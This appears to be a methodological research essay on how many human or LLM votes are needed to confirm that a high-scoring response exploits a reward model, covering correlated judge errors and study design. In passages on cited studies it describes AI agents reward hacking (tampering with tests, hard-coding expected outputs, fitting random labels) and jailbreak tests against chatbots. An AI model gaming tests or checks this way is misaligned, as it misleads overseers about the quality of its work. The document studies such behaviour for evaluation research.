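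The evidence needed also depends on how many candidates are bad. Here the odds that a candidate is bad start at 100 to 900. Each rejection multiplies them by 0.95/0.5 = 1.9, so five rejections in a row raise them to about 2.75 to 1, a probability of 73%, and eight raise the probability to 95%. If only 10 of the 1,000 candidates were bad, five rejections would give 20%. If half were bad, five would give 96%. A researcher can estimate the starting share by having a large panel judge a random sample of the candidates.

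Real candidates won't fall neatly into two kinds. If 70% of people rejected each of the 900, requiring at least 18 rejections out of 20 would confirm about 32 of them. Those confirmations would be mistakes if the standard is near-universal rejection, but not if a majority preference is enough.

In *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases*, Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy (2026) had to deal with chance results in a real search for biases. They used a language model to propose features that might raise a reward model's score, such as triple spaces between words. Other language models rewrote responses to add or remove each feature while changing as little else as possible. A feature counted as a bias if it raised the reward model's score on average but an LLM judge usually preferred the version without it.

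They used the Bonferroni correction to account for the number of features tested. It multiplies each p-value (the probability of a result at least this extreme if there were no effect) by the number of candidates. Seventeen features passed both this test and a manual check. On new prompts, only 10 of the 17 passed again for both the reward model and the judge, although this final test was also stricter.

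Applying the same correction to votes would require many of them. To keep the chance of even one false confirmation among 1,000 candidates below 5%, a contested response must have no more than a 0.005% chance of being confirmed. A unanimous rule would need 15 rejections to meet that limit, and it would miss more than half of the bad candidates. Requiring 19 rejections out of 20 also meets the limit and would find 74 of the 100 bad candidates.

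### When judges make the same mistakes

These calculations assume that annotators vote independently, meaning that once the share of people who reject a response is known, one annotator's vote gives no further information about another's. Shared bias breaks this assumption. Suppose the researcher recruits all the annotators from a group that dislikes long lists, and 180 of the 900 contested candidates are long lists that everyone in the group rejects. If five annotators must all reject a candidate to confirm it, they confirm about 77 bad candidates and 203 contested ones, so only 28% of the confirmed exploits are bad. If ten must all reject it, the share falls to 25%, because the larger panel fails to confirm more of the bad candidates but still confirms all 180 lists.

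One way to express the loss is as an effective number of votes,

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ),

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine language models classify the logical relation between sentences and compared their answers with the majority of 100 people. The correlation was 0.391, so the nine judges were worth 2.18 independent ones. However many similar judges someone added, the total would stay below about 2.6. When all nine agreed, they were wrong 9.1% of the time, compared with about 0.02% if their errors had been independent.

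Some of those errors may be defensible minority readings. But even where at least 80% of people agreed, the nine judges were worth only 2.67 votes. Kohli estimates that ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes on the same tasks, assuming annotators are interchangeable.

More accurate judges don't necessarily make more independent errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 on 400 preference pairs. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, but the correlation between their errors was 0.56, so together they provide about as much independent information as 1.4 independent judges. Hossain and colleagues caution that this figure doesn't predict how accurate a majority vote will be.

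With enough attempts, a search can also exploit a judge's errors. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) examines tests that try to get harmful answers from chatbots, in one case with up to 10,000 attempts per request. Researchers usually count such a test as successful if an LLM judge flags any response as harmful. People labelled 6,642 flagged responses, and their labels showed that after so much sampling, a single flagged response was weak evidence that the chatbot had produced anything harmful. Agreement among judges didn't solve the problem, because on some requests the judges were nearly unanimous and still disagreed with people.

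The researchers recommend collecting several flagged responses per request. If one flagged response in five is really harmful and the judge's errors are independent, there is an 89% chance that at least one of ten flagged responses is harmful. That supports the claim that the chatbot can produce harmful answers, but it doesn't identify which of the ten are harmful.

### Do people agree on what counts as reward hacking?

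People can agree closely on whether a specific violation occurred. Three 2026 studies measured agreement on labels for reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns a high reward without doing the intended task.

*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) gave AI agents three machine-learning tasks, each with a shortcut that raises the public score but fails on hidden data. In one task, an agent can copy answers from nearly identical examples. In another, it can look up earlier results from the same source, such as the same device. In the third, the correct labels are coin flips, so any score above 50% comes from luck or from fitting the public labels. Two LLM judges assessed 1,258 runs and could answer "unclear".

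In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) labelled attempts at programming problems for shortcuts such as tampering with tests or hard-coding the expected outputs. A person then audited 305 of the attempts with help from a language model, without seeing the labels. In *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*, Biddulph and Carroll (2026) wrote a definition of hacking for each of their settings, such as giving a wrong answer because a hint suggested it. Two people each applied these definitions to 120 cases.

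| Study | What the labels recorded | Who agreed | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prasad and colleagues | Copying from near-duplicates | Two LLM judges | 97.6% | 0.94 |
| Prasad and colleagues | Looking up results from the same source | Two LLM judges | 96.7% | 0.89 |
| Prasad and colleagues | Fitting random labels | Two LLM judges | 86.4% | 0.52 |
| Jiang and colleagues | Taking a coding shortcut | Final labels and a human auditor | 97.0% | 0.94 |
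| Biddulph and Carroll | Hacking as defined for each setting | Two people | 93% | 0.85 |

The judges in BaitBench had an overall kappa of 0.87. They agreed least on the random-labels task, where they had to decide how far above 50% a score could be before luck was no longer a good explanation. One judge flagged 11.7% of those runs and the other flagged 21.0%. The low kappa on this task partly reflects how rare the flags were, since the same agreement rate would give a kappa of 0.73 if each judge had flagged half the runs. But the agreement rate was also about 10 percentage points lower than on the other tasks.

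Prasad and colleagues also compared the judges with human labels on a small set of deliberately difficult cases. The two judges agreed on 23 of these cases, and the human label matched theirs in 18.

People can agree that something happened and still disagree about how to classify or judge it. In the study by Jiang and colleagues, the auditor agreed with the exact category of shortcut only 78.5% of the time. Some of the prompts also told the model to make the tests pass "by any means necessary", so taking a shortcut followed the instructions. Jiang and colleagues dealt with this by stating that they judged whether the program was a general solution of the kind the task's designer wanted.

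### Four ways to classify a candidate

A researcher can confirm a candidate exploit if the response has a checkable failure, nearly all annotators reject it, a named group rejects it, or it fails a written standard. Candidates that annotators still disagree about can go into a separate "contested" category.

A checkable failure, such as an invented citation or a program that doesn't run, needs the fewest people to confirm it. But checks also produce false reports when a researcher searches many responses. If a check is wrong 3% of the time, it will report failures in about 27 of 900 sound responses. A second, independent check with the same error rate would leave about one of those false reports. The researcher must also explain why the failure matters, because a trivial slip doesn't make a response bad.

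Near-unanimous rejection suits responses that are plainly bad but contain no single fact to check, such as an answer that goes off topic. Some evidence suggests that unanimous verdicts are more reliable. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), an expert relabelled 120 items from a hate-speech dataset without seeing the crowd's labels. The expert agreed with the crowd's majority on 88.3% of all items and on 96.3% of those where the crowd was unanimous, though the expert and the crowd could still have made the same mistakes.

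In their search for reward-model biases, He and colleagues required much less evidence. They kept a feature only if the reward model had contradicted a human preference that wasn't a tie and changing the feature moved the score as predicted. The human preference is weak evidence that the response was bad, since a single recorded label may be a minority view.

Rejection by a named group or standard is a suitable test when people's values differ. The conclusion then names that group or standard, as in "an exploit by OpenAI's rule against sycophancy". Choosing the group after seeing the votes would make false confirmations common. Suppose a researcher has ten groups of five annotators and confirms a candidate if any group rejects it unanimously. Each contested candidate then has a 27% chance of being confirmed, so about 245 of the 900 would be.

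With a contested category, a researcher doesn't have to call every candidate either an exploit or a good response. With 20 annotators, for example, the researcher could confirm a candidate if at least 18 reject it, call it contested if 6 to 14 do, and collect more votes if 15 to 17 do. A response that half of all annotators would reject would land in the contested range about 96% of the time. *Are we chasing ghosts?* (2026) found that 20 annotators per item were enough for a reasonably reliable estimate of polarization among annotators. Collecting 20 votes on each of 1,000 candidates is expensive, but a cheaper first round can remove most of them.

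### Running the confirming round

Suppose three annotators judge all 1,000 candidates, and only those that all three reject go forward. About 86 bad candidates and 113 contested ones remain. Ten new annotators then judge each of these, and the researcher confirms those that at least nine reject, which leaves about 78 bad candidates and one contested one. The two rounds take about 5,000 judgments, as many as asking five people about every candidate, but over 98% of the confirmed exploits are bad, compared with 73% under the five-person method.

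The second round should use new annotators and report their votes separately. A contested candidate reaches that round only because three people happened to reject it. Seven new votes on it would split evenly on average, but adding the original three would raise the expected rejection rate from 50% to 65%. Asking the same people again wouldn't help much, since they may remember their answers.

Statisticians call this inflation the winner's curse. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) measured it in systems that repeatedly test new versions of themselves on the same items and keep the promising ones. After 19 rounds, the scores used for selection overstated the real gain by an average of 10.8 points with 16 items, 6.1 with 64 and 1.8 with 256.

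Reusing the selection data isn't always harmful. *When the Winner's Curse Protects* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, reuse doesn't raise the risk of wrongly replacing a selected model with a new one, because the selected model's inflated score is harder to beat. With exploits, however, the inflation makes a false confirmation more likely.

Annotators in the confirming round shouldn't know which response came from the search, or they may look harder for faults in it. They will recognise gibberish anyway, but blinding is useful for the disputed cases, such as long, tidy answers. The researcher should also randomise the response order and fix the rule for confirmation before seeing any votes.

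Control pairs show how often the procedure wrongly confirms a response as low quality. The researcher mixes in ordinary responses from outside the search that people have already accepted, and treats them like candidates. If the rule confirms 6 of 200 controls, its false-confirmation rate is about 3%, which would mean about 27 false confirmations among 900 similar candidates. The controls should resemble the candidates in length and format. If the candidates are long lists and the controls are single sentences, the controls won't reveal a dislike of lists that annotators share.

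Annotators also need a way to say that two responses are equally good. Suppose that 40% of people have no preference about a contested candidate, 30% reject it and 30% prefer it. If people must choose, all five annotators will reject it about 3% of the time. If they can declare a tie, and a tie doesn't count as a rejection, this happens only 0.24% of the time, and false confirmations fall from 28 to about 2. Dropping the tied votes would undo much of this benefit. A tie option also does little when people hold strong and opposite views.

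Researchers can use an "unsure" option to find which candidates need a closer look before anyone counts the votes. In *VeriTrail* (2025), annotators checked claims against source documents and could mark their uncertainty. They agreed less often on the claims they had marked. The researchers reviewed the disagreements and found that some were errors and others were reasonable differences in interpretation.

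### Would strict rules miss subtle exploits?

Neither a strict voting rule nor a looser one will catch an exploit that most annotators don't notice, and a critic could argue that these are the worst exploits. If most annotators prefer a response because they miss a false claim in it, the researcher would have to find the claim and treat it as a checkable failure.

The objection is stronger when a response is slightly worse in a way that no one can check. If 65% of people reject a response, it has only about a 1% chance of getting 18 rejections out of 20. A researcher would need about 85 votes to have an 80% chance of showing that a majority rejects it. Even then, a majority preference alone wouldn't show that the response is bad.

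Strict rules leave such cases unconfirmed, but that doesn't mean the responses are good. Developers can still investigate them, or take precautions if the possible harm is serious. They can also use suspected exploits as training data, as Bukharin and colleagues did, if they accept that some of the labels will be wrong. The strict rules apply to public claims that a particular response is bad.

### Claims about many responses

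Researchers can often show that a group of high-scoring responses is worse on average even when they can't show that any particular one is bad. If they collect one vote on each of the 1,000 candidates, each from a different person, the expected rejection rate is 0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 95% = 54.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 51.4% to 57.6%. If ordinary responses lose half of such comparisons, the candidates are worse as a group. Researchers can't tell from one vote per response which ones are bad, or whether 100 are terrible or all 1,000 are slightly worse.

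Claims about groups can also cover features that people disagree about. Bharadwaj and colleagues found that three language models used as judges chose the more flattering of two responses about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. The human votes were too divided to show that any particular flattering response was low quality, but they show that the models overestimate how many people prefer flattery.

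The analysis must not treat several votes on one pair as if they came from different pairs. Hossain and colleagues had ten LLM judges compare responses and tested the results twice, once counting each vote as an observation and once counting each pair. For one kind of prompt, counting votes gave a statistically significant difference in 28% of samples where counting pairs did not. The same problem can arise with human votes if a few unusual pairs sway all the annotators.

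For a fixed budget, it isn't clear whether more responses or more votes per response give a more reliable average. *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating more documents once each gave more stable rankings of systems than rating half as many twice. *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* (2024) found that fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each could be more reproducible. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for how each annotator behaves across items, which raised the best number of annotators per item from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. A claim about one response doesn't involve this trade-off, because votes on other responses can't replace votes on that one.

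Anyone reporting an average must also state which prompts it covers. Wang and colleagues found that adding a list changed a reward model's score by an average of only 0.02 points across a broad mix of prompts, but raised it by 2.30 points when users asked for instructions for everyday tasks.

A reliable average also doesn't show whether a feature is a fault. One of the ten biases that passed the final test was towards suggesting that a user who believes a conspiracy theory talk to a mental health professional if the topic is causing them distress. The LLM judge favoured responses without this suggestion, but the reward model favoured responses with it, and some people would too.
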